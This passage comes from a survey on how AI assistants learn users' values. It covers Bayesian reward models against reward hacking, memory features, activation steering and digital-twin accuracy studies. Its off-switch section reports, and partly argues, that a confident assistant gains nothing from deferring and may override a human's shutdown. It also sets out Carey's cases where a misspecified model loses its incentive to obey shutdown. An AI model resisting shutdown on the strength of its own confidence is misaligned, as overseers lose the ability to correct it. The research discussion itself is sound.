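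Averaging an ensemble's scores can also help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when an assistant is trained on the average of n models, its shortfall from the ideal assistant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models roughly halves it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and Banerjee and colleagues make a similar assumption. Ten models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate impossible connections by the same amount, and their agreement would then look like reliability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such shared biases to future work.

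Bayesian reward models try to represent uncertainty within one network, which takes less compute than training ten. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of factors, most of them zero. The factors and their weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model is the special case with no uncertainty in either. The method pushes most weights towards zero to try to remove features that only correlate with good answers, such as length.

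With 40,000 training comparisons and a small base model, their method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. Its scores also depended less on answer length. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for theirs.

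The evidence that it produces better assistants is weaker. Duan and colleagues used their reward model to train two language models and tested them on eight benchmarks. One model's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but a single trivia test accounted for more than half of the gain. The other's barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%. The paper reports larger gains, but its averages for the untrained models don't match the individual results. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the first model's answers to the untrained version's 51% of the time, with 18% ties. That comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian method, because an ordinary reward model might have helped too.

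Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, apply the idea to individual comparisons. Their network outputs the mean and concentration of a distribution over the probability that one answer is preferred to another. It also takes example preferences in its input, so it can adapt to new preferences without retraining. Its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the researchers gave it more examples.

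Hong and colleagues' training method also stops the loss from pushing scores ever further apart when choices are unanimous. With a uniform prior, the loss for a single choice is lowest when the predicted probability of that choice is 67%, or 92% if the designer makes the prior a tenth as strong. This guarantees only that the reward model's confidence stays finite, although they present it as a guarantee against over-optimisation. A modest score in favour of an impossible connection is still an error, and an assistant will be able to exploit it if the penalty on drift is weak enough.

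These methods produce a more cautious score, which the assistant then optimises. None of them makes the assistant keep learning about the person while it works.

### The off-switch game

An assistant that expects to learn from the person has a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2016 with the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which a robot is considering an action of unknown value u to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human allows the action exactly when u is positive, the expected payoffs are

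act: E[u]; switch off: 0; wait: E[max(u, 0)]

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the assistant is about to change the traveller's ticket to E, and switching it off would leave them with A. Acting is worth 1.35 on average, as in the earlier table. Waiting for the traveller's decision is worth 2.55, because they will stop the change if price matters most to them. The assistant leaves the switch alone because the traveller's decision contains information it lacks, not because a separate rule tells it to obey.

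People make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. If the traveller makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 2.55 − 3.75ε, so the assistant should wait only if it expects them to be wrong less than 32% of the time.

A common objection is that this deference disappears as the system learns. Once the assistant is 99% confident that time matters most, it will defer only if it expects the traveller to be wrong less than about 3% of the time. If it becomes certain, it gains nothing from waiting, so even a tiny chance that the traveller will make a mistake is enough reason to ignore the switch. A person would therefore be unable to stop the system when it was most confident.

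One reply is that a helpful assistant should behave this way. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot can outperform the human giving it orders only if it sometimes disobeys. If the assistant is right about the traveller's values and the traveller pressed the wrong button, overriding the traveller gives them what they wanted. Designers can also keep the system uncertain, for instance by having it assume that values change, so that old bookings gradually count for less. This keeps the switch useful but causes more interruptions.

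The first reply assumes the confidence is justified, which Ryan Carey challenged in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). He constructed cases in which a mistake in the system's set of reward functions removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a programmer includes only two hypotheses, that the traveller cares about time a little and that they care about it a lot, and E is worth buying under both. If the traveller presses the switch because of the price, the assistant has to conclude that they pressed it by mistake. Pressing it again doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. Hadfield-Menell similarly reports that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about may go on making mistakes indefinitely, however many orders it observes.

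Defenders can respond by widening the set of hypotheses, or by having the system treat a surprising order as a sign that its hypotheses are incomplete. Both changes make the failure less likely, but they rely on further assumptions that a programmer could get wrong. Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. This seems right for the off switch, because a safeguard against a faulty model shouldn't depend on that model being correct. Uncertainty about values still gives an assistant a good reason to consult people in ordinary cases.

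### Will assistance games scale?

On a sceptical view, researchers had good reason to abandon assistance games, which were hard to apply to large models and produced few useful ideas. Even the plainly true observation that people are still learning what they like led to no practical algorithm for taking it into account.

Some researchers try to build assistants that help people without inferring what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that inferring a person's intentions can be difficult in complicated settings, and instead trains an assistant to increase the person's influence over what happens. The method worked in a cooperative cooking game and in simpler tests. It avoids wrong guesses about values, but an assistant that only keeps options open can't tell a traveller which flight would suit them.

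Laidlaw and colleagues are more optimistic, and their results weaken the claim that assistance games are intractable. They propose applying the method to chatbots by treating each message as an action. Designers would write many tasks that people might want done, and one language model would play a user with one of these tasks in mind. The assistant would have to work out the task during the conversation, and a second language model, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the reward would come at the end of the conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain nothing by persuading the simulated user that a failed task had succeeded, as long as the judge could tell the difference.

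This proposal was untested when it was published. A coding assistant would be the easiest case, since hidden tests could be used to check its code. For an assistant helping a traveller who isn't sure what kind of holiday they want, designers would have to rely on one model to simulate how the traveller talks and another to predict what would satisfy them. The assistant could learn to exploit the errors in both models.

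## How do today's language-model assistants model their users?

In an assistance game, the assistant updates its beliefs about the person after everything they do. Today's chatbots rely mostly on stored notes about each user, written by the user or a language model, and draw on them when they seem relevant. A user model can also consist of numbers, such as the vector a personalised reward model computes for each person or a direction a designer adds to a network's internal activity. Some user models exist only in that internal activity, as inferences the network makes while processing a conversation.

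### Memories and profiles

ChatGPT's memory has changed from a list of notes to something closer to a profile. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the changes. The first version, from April 2024, saved individual notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes went out of date, and anything that wasn't saved was lost. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that uses past conversations to determine what to remember. The 2026 version uses this process to maintain a summary of the user, and changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

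According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read the memory summary, correct it or ask ChatGPT not to mention something again. A list of sources may appear below a reply that used personal information.

OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not include everything that shaped a reply. Asking ChatGPT not to mention something doesn't delete it, and a note saved from a chat may remain after the user deletes the chat. A traveller who wants to remove "prefers short flights" may have to delete the note, the chat it came from and any file or email that contains the same information.

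Notes also lack the degrees of belief that a posterior would have. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user prefers hotels with strong air conditioning, but ChatGPT's reply calls this a "hard gate" and "unusually strict". The user may have said as much in an earlier chat, but a preference and a strict requirement lead to different bookings when the only hotel near the office has weak air conditioning. An assistant with a belief-based value model could assign some probability to each and ask the user which is right, whereas a note records that uncertainty only if its writer mentioned it.

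### Learning what to write down

A language model that hasn't been specifically trained to summarise users often picks out the wrong things. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, tested this on simulated users, half of whom wanted to talk about cats and half about dogs. Without that training, a model wrote in one summary that the user liked "short, factual information", which doesn't help predict whether they will choose a response about cats. Their method, PLUS, trains the summariser to write whatever best predicts the user's choices.

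Each training example contains some of a user's past conversations and two new answers, one of which the user preferred. The summariser reads the conversations and writes a summary, z. A reward model reads z alongside each answer and scores the preferred answer r(w | z) and the rejected one r(l | z). The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, with the summary as an extra input:

loss = −log σ(r(w | z) − r(l | z))

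The reward model learns by minimising this loss directly. The summariser needs reinforcement learning, with the negative of the loss as its reward, because a summary's usefulness can't be measured until it is finished. Training alternates between the two networks, so the reward model gets better at using the summaries while the summariser learns to include the information that lowers the loss.

Suppose a traveller prefers an answer that recommends the short flight, B. Given the summary "often travels for work", the reward model might score that answer only 0.2 higher than the alternative, and the summariser would receive a reward of −0.60. Given "pays extra to save time", the reward model might score it 2 higher, and the summariser would receive −0.13. Over many comparisons, the summariser learns to write summaries like the second one.

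Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with several alternatives, including Poddar and colleagues' user vectors. In the first two columns below, simulated users cared about different qualities in an answer, such as helpfulness and honesty. For the last column, the researchers trained the systems on users who liked cats or dogs, then tested how well the systems predicted the choices of users who liked rabbits or birds.

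| What the reward model knows about the user | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | New animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| A vector | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Their past choices in full | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| An untrained summary | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| A PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| Their true preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

With two kinds of user, a PLUS summary was as useful as the truth. With four, the summary closed about half the gap. PLUS's advantage over untrained summaries on new animals is less certain, because both figures have a margin of error of about ten points. The vector method did well in its own researchers' tests but barely improved on a shared reward model here. Nam and colleagues suspect that reducing a user's history to a fixed list of numbers loses too much information. A stronger summariser didn't solve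 the problem either. Without the training, GPT-4o's summaries gave 59.3% and 60.8% in the first two tests, even with a larger reward model.

The improvement was much smaller with real people. The researchers trained PLUS on 1,000 participants from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people in 75 countries and various chatbots. Given five of a person's conversations, PLUS correctly predicted their choices in a sixth 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a single reward model shared by everyone. It predicted poorly for people who weren't in the training data. Yet when GPT-4o was given PLUS summaries of 308 such people, its answers scored higher than its ordinary ones 72% of the time. The scores came from another reward model, trained on what participants said they wanted from a chatbot, so the result shows that the answers better matched their survey responses, not necessarily that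 they would have liked them more.

PLUS combines the two approaches to learning values. Like reward modelling, it fits a score to comparisons, but the score depends on a written description of the user that can change as evidence arrives. A user could read and correct this description, although Nam and colleagues leave editing to future work.

A PLUS summary still isn't a posterior. After the traveller's four bookings, the Bayesian system assigned an 85% probability to time mattering most. PLUS would write one summary, which might include a "probably". The reward model might learn to make milder predictions when that word appears, but nothing makes the word correspond to 85%. Generating 20 summaries and counting how many disagree wouldn't fix this, because training rewards each summary separately and so encourages the summariser to write the most predictive one every time. When the traveller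 makes another booking, PLUS can write a new summary from the longer history, but no rule determines how much it should differ from the old one. Without probabilities for the alternatives, PLUS also can't calculate which question would be most informative.

### A direction instead of a description

People often find it easier to correct an answer than to describe what they like. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn such corrections into a user model that contains no text. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. UPSHIFT records the activations for the model's first answer in a conversation and again for an answer it gives after the user has asked for changes, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". It then subtracts the first list from the second and averages the differences over the user's conversations:

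v = the average over conversations of (activations after feedback − activations before)

When the user asks something new, the system adds α × v to the activations in one layer, where α sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, and the system doesn't need to process the old conversations again.

The averaging is supposed to separate the user's lasting preferences from everything else that changed. Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers, one reflecting brevity and the other the topic. If the differences in three conversations are (2, 3), (2, −4) and (2, 1), the average is (2, 0), so the topic cancels out and the preference for brevity remains. This works only if the user wants the same thing each time. Someone who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home may end up with an average that suits neither setting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction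 provides no way to select different preferences for different tasks.

The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users, played by a language model using public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant. Another language model then read the user's profile and compared answers on ten new topics, without knowing which came from the modified assistant. The researchers converted these judgements to Elo ratings. With the best settings, the rating of the smaller of two assistants rose from 1,364 to 1,605, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four in five comparisons against the unmodified version. The larger assistant improved by a similar amount.

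For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions computed from other people's conversations. On the smaller assistant, the user's own direction rated only 32 to 72 points higher, depending on the settings. This suggests that much of the 241-point gain came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted, rather than from modelling the individual, though the comparison is rough because it covered few users. No real person judged any of the answers.

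A direction is also harder to inspect than a summary, because a user can't look at thousands of numbers and notice that one is wrong. If the user has tended to ask for more agreement, the direction may make the assistant flatter them. A direction also works only with the model it came from, so a new version of the assistant would need a new direction.

### Inferences that nobody stored

A language model can infer things about its user without a memory feature. A question about pensions, or the spelling "colour", is evidence about who is asking, and the model may represent what it infers in its activations without ever including it in a reply.

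Researchers can look for such conclusions with a probe. They collect conversations with users whose characteristics they know, record the activations h, and fit weights a and b so that σ(a · h + b) predicts a given characteristic. If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the activations contain the information. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open version of Llama 2. They displayed the results on a dashboard beside the chat and let users change them, which also changed the model's answers. Users valued seeing what the system had inferred, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers.

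Someone has to choose a probe's categories in advance. In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, instead trained a decoder, a language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about the user in words. This allows a much wider range of questions, but a capable decoder may also infer something the original model had not.

Accurate inferences alone therefore don't show that an assistant relies on them, as Tsvilodub and colleagues found with Gemma. The dashboard allowed a better test because people could change an inference and see whether the answers changed. However, the four characteristics on the dashboard aren't values. An assistant that correctly infers that a traveller is a student still has to guess whether they'd rather save money or time, and that guess may be based on a stereotype.

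### Remembering a preference and acting on it

An assistant can remember a preference and still not follow it. Wang and colleagues measured both abilities in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a benchmark called PrefEval. In each example, the user reveals a preference, talks about unrelated things, and then makes a request to which the preference applies. The model identified the right preference 78.4% of the time but followed it in only 68.8% of its answers. UPSHIFT, which adds a direction computed from the conversation, raised these figures to 83.6% and 76.4%, narrowing the gap from 9.6 points to 7.2. Adding the direction more strongly made both figures slightly worse.

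OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT show a similar pattern. Between 2025 and 2026, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, while adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The 11.5-point difference in 2026 suggests that following preferences remains harder than recalling facts. However, the two tests covered different things, so the difference doesn't directly measure the gap between knowing about a user and acting on that knowledge.

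Preferences about the assistant's own behaviour seem to be especially difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a benchmark for things like how much an assistant should explain and whether it should ask before sending a message. There are 14 such preferences, each with one setting for work and another for personal life, which may differ. The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with their names and workplaces changed so that a model can't rely on having read about the programmes. (Given the original identities, a model guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly. Given the disguised ones, it guessed 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance.)

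Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with the assistant and never states a setting outright. The assistant has to learn the settings from the user's reactions, such as irritation at an unnecessary question. Each user changes their mind five times in response to events. For instance, a user might start insisting on approving messages after the assistant sends one too early.

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with each of four language models. The three that search past interactions for relevant passages did no better than no memory. This makes sense if a complaint about an unwanted phone call in March shares few words with a decision about sending an email in June. The fourth system, which keeps its memories in files, chose the right setting more often, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as using a work preference in personal matters.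 Even when the assistant had the correct preference available, it had trouble departing from its default behaviour. Better storage would not solve that last problem, because it occurs after the system has found the information.

### Feeling understood and being modelled accurately

A user model can also seem right to the person it describes without being very accurate. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) examined both how right such a model seemed and how accurate it was. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, through personal and professional networks, to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed a standard questionnaire of 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values, and rated how much each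 one resembled them on a six-point scale.

A language model then used the chats to map the topics each person had discussed, answer questions in their voice and fill in the questionnaire on their behalf. The participants judged the results in a long interview. They gave the map 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately. They rated the answers based on their chats about 4.8 out of 6 for resemblance, and answers based on random values about 3.6. By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values.

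The model did less well on the questionnaire. Its answer matched the participant's own 30.1% of the time and came within one point of it 63.6% of the time. Random answers would come within one point between a third and a half of the time, so the model did better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. The model's scores for whole values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own. When people compared an unlabelled chart of their questionnaire results with the model's version, 15 of the 20 chose their own.

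Even the 63.6% may overstate how well the model distinguished between people. Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, given how often each answer occurs.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Personal achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Material wealth and power | 49.2% | 0.11 |
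| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's predictions for freedom of thought were close three times in four, but its kappa was almost zero. Most participants probably rated this value similarly, so predicting the same rating for everyone would have worked about as well. Participants' answers to the three items on this value were also inconsistent with each other, which makes any prediction hard to assess.

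Some mistakes came from treating silence as evidence. One participant rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the language model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. In a belief-based value model, silence counts against a value only if people who hold it would probably have mentioned it, and few people discuss national security with a friend who asks about their day. The language model also took another participant's account of a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

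The first participant's reaction is more worrying. After reading the model's explanation, he started to agree with it and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, since several people admitted to misreading questions or giving answers that were more aspirational than true. But a fluent explanation could have produced the same reaction even if it was wrong. Approval given after reading the model's reasons is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The questionnaire is also only a partial check, because it measures what people believe about their own values.

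## How accurately do learned models predict individual people?

Yun and colleagues checked a chatbot's model of its users against the answers of 20 people. Larger tests use digital twins, which are language models given data about one person, such as an interview or old survey answers, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers put the same questions to the real person and compare the answers. Published accuracy figures run from about 50% to about 90%, but much of that range comes from differences in how researchers calculate accuracy.

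### How to score a prediction

Suppose five travellers rate how much they care about saving time on a scale from 1 to 7, and answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A common measure is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

A twin that predicts 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. In studies that count only exact matches, the same prediction would score zero.

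People's own answers also vary over time. If the travellers answer again two weeks later and say 4, 4, 4, 6 and 6, three of them have moved by one point, and their first answers predict their second with an accuracy of 0.90. It seems unfair to expect a twin to be more accurate than that, so researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency to get a relative accuracy.

A third measure is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated. Here is how some simple predictions do on all three measures.

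| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random answer | 0.64 | 71% | 0 |
| 5 for everyone | 0.80 | 89% | none, as nothing varies |
| Two points too low for everyone | 0.67 | 74% | 1 |
| The travellers' own second answers | 0.90 | 100% | 0.87 |

Predicting 5 for everyone gives a relative accuracy of 89% without using any information about individuals. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a baseline, the score of a model that has no personal data. Correlation has the opposite weakness, because adding the same error to every prediction doesn't change it.

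Some studies correlate answers across questions instead of across people, which usually gives a higher correlation. For example, nearly everyone rates safety above legroom, so a twin that predicts only this shared preference will match each traveller's pattern of answers quite well, even though it predicts the same answers for every traveller.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make a twin, the researchers put the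 interview transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. They left out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

The first version of the study used GPT-4o and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the survey. Twins given only demographic facts reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for studying AI copies of people. In 2026 the study's researchers corrected some analysis errors that did not change the main result, and reran the study on Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives exact matches on the survey, and the last column divides them by the participants' own consistency.

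| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The participants' own consistency is 20.2 points above that baseline. Demographics close about one point of this gap, the interview closes half of it, and the interview and survey together close two-thirds. The gains from the interview and survey are large, and they must come from information about the individual.

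The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Much of the transcript was redundant, since the twins still matched 67.1% of answers with a random 80% of it removed.

Adding the two-hour interview and survey did not improve predictions in the games, where people chose how much money to share, keep or entrust to someone else. The average error was 0.29 of the scale with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 when the prediction was always the average choice. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so there was room to improve. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money is at stake.

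Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They did so after designing the study and collecting the data, but before the revisions. The interviews are not public, so outsiders can't rebuild the twins that use them.

### The mega-study

Outsiders can test predictions about individuals with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025 of answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. Digital twins built from it, which are models of individual participants, were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing. That is 88% of the accuracy participants achieved in matching their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody had compared these twins with ones given only demographic information.

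Peng and colleagues made that comparison on new questions. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes and invited people from the dataset back to take part; 1,784 did. The outcomes included whether someone would share a particular news article, apply for a certain job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of one person's earlier answers. Accuracy here is the distance measure, not exact matching.

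| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. They helped more with the correlation, but 0.2 is still weak, roughly the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. (The model that knew nothing scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

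On a single question, correlation can improve much more than accuracy. When people rated how much they felt a lack of control, using the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' predictions reflected the differences between people much better, but were hardly any closer to each person's actual rating.

The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their mean answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the people's mean answer, a slightly larger error than one would expect from averaging the answers of ten real participants.

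### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds, including insufficient individuation and stereotyping. The twins showed insufficient individuation because their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also an average of 0.252 of the scale away from those of the person they represented, but only 0.175 away from those of a model with no personal data. They showed stereotyping because their answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins given only demographic data.

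Some of this lack of variety is reasonable. If the available information supports a correlation of only 0.2 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation one fifth that of the answers. An assistant that knows little about a traveller is therefore right to guess close to the average. The lack of variety is a bigger problem for researchers who want to use twins to study how people differ.

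Digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this representation bias. The twins also had ideological biases. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of algorithmic hiring and less concern about intrusive targeted advertising than those of their human counterparts. An assistant with these biases would make the same mistakes for many of its users.

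The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected facts about fees and surcharges that the participants didn't know, and tended to be those of someone good with numbers. In a newly designed test, the twins also showed no default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a classic version of the test, probably because the published result was in the model's training data, so a twin can match human behavior on a famous experiment by reproducing published findings.

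Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

Park and colleagues' rerun on Claude Opus 5.5 is more encouraging. Given only demographics, the model's survey answers agreed with those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, and with the person's own answers 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the uninformed model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The stereotyping result also reversed, though by a small margin. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and there was almost no partisan lean. But the twins were as hyper-rational in the economic games as before.

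### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The 88% for Twin-2K-500 and the 0.748 in the mega-study look far apart mainly because only the 88% is relative to people's own consistency. But Park and colleagues' richest twins beat demographics by 12 points, while Peng and colleagues' beat them by almost nothing, and that difference is too large to remove by converting between measures.

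The most likely cause is how closely the evidence relates to the questions being predicted. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, work and politics, and someone who has talked about their life for two hours has probably touched on all of them. More than half of the questions used to build the mega-study's twins came from personality tests, which are little help in predicting whether a person would share a given article.

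A comparison in the mega-study supports this. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method, XGBoost, on the same personal data and on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 of those answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen none of them, were as accurate as XGBoost trained on about 180. So a better language model might have done slightly better, but the personal data probably didn't contain much more useful information.

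Better models predict people more accurately when the data are informative. Park and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models the same prompt and the same interviews with 50 participants. Accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Claude Opus 5.5 at 70%. The participants themselves were 80% consistent.

Other twin studies from 2026 fit the same explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that covers topics such as employment, family and time use. On 183 held-back questions, the best accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, with Qwen 3. This correlation is three times the one in the mega-study, plausibly because answers in such a survey often imply one another, as when a person's working hours can be largely inferred from their job.

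In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They used Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 to try to predict the exact answers they gave later. These are the results for the panel's regular questionnaires, on topics such as health, work and politics.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
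|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | – | – |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Background, a profile and relevant past answers | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Twins given a person's history scored about two points higher than twins given the person's background. Twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for people with unusual answers. This is a problem for a personal assistant, because a good default would already serve people with common tastes well, and people with unusual tastes are the ones who need a model of their own.

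Newer models perform about as well as earlier ones on Twin-2K-500. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 17 decision-making tasks from the dataset. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, in line with the original 72%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. Correlations across questions were much higher. Most of the models still showed hyper-rationality. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects that the human participants had shown, such as a bias towards one's own side, but the other five models reproduced only between five and seven.

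Personal data can also fail to improve predictions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three open models to fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and they often stayed near the middle of the scale for people whose scores were extreme. These models are old by the standards of 2026. Still, what people post online seems to be much poorer evidence than what they say when asked.

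### Does the model pick up the value or the surface feature?

A twin could predict a person's familiar choices well and still misrepresent the reasons for them. Suppose a traveller has always booked short flights, all of which happened to be with the same airline. A twin that models them as caring about time and one that models them as caring about the airline will make identical predictions until a short flight is available with a different airline.

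Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, created this situation deliberately by pairing values, such as justice or avoiding harm, with surface features, such as a formal or informal style. A language model first receives 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chooses between two AI tools. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swaps the styles, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally and the one that promotes justice writes formally. The model has to predict which tool the user would choose.

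The researchers tested nine models: two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1 and two of Llama 3. On average, the models chose the option with the user's value 30% of the time. The larger model in a pair was usually no better, and often slightly worse.

There are two options, so a model that understood nothing would follow the value about half the time. A model that follows it only 30% of the time has found a pattern in the examples, the style, and follows that fairly consistently. The forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* correctly describes the result as worse than chance, but this description makes the models sound incompetent.

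It is less clear whether that is a mistake. Both readings predict every example perfectly, so by Bayes' rule no number of examples can shift belief from one to the other. The models' results were consistent with this, at 31%, 30% and 30% for the three numbers of examples. The prediction therefore depends on what the model assumed beforehand about why people choose AI tools, and many people do choose software for its manner. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict that a person will choose by the value, and they consider differences between models more informative than the raw rate.

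The value may still be the better basis for action. The benchmark measures how well a model predicts what the user would probably choose, but an assistant acting for someone also has to weigh how bad a wrong guess would be, as with the expensive express flight. If ignoring the user's wish to avoid harm would be much worse than getting the style wrong, following the value can be right even when style is the more likely explanation. The test also ruled out clarifying questions, because it accepted only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer.

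Ambiguity can't explain everything, though. In a follow-up, the researchers told the models outright to go by the underlying value, and the average rose only to 33%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring highest at 44%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. The models did well when the researchers named the values that the options embodied, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value a set of choices has in common. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

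## Can behaviour alone settle what someone values?

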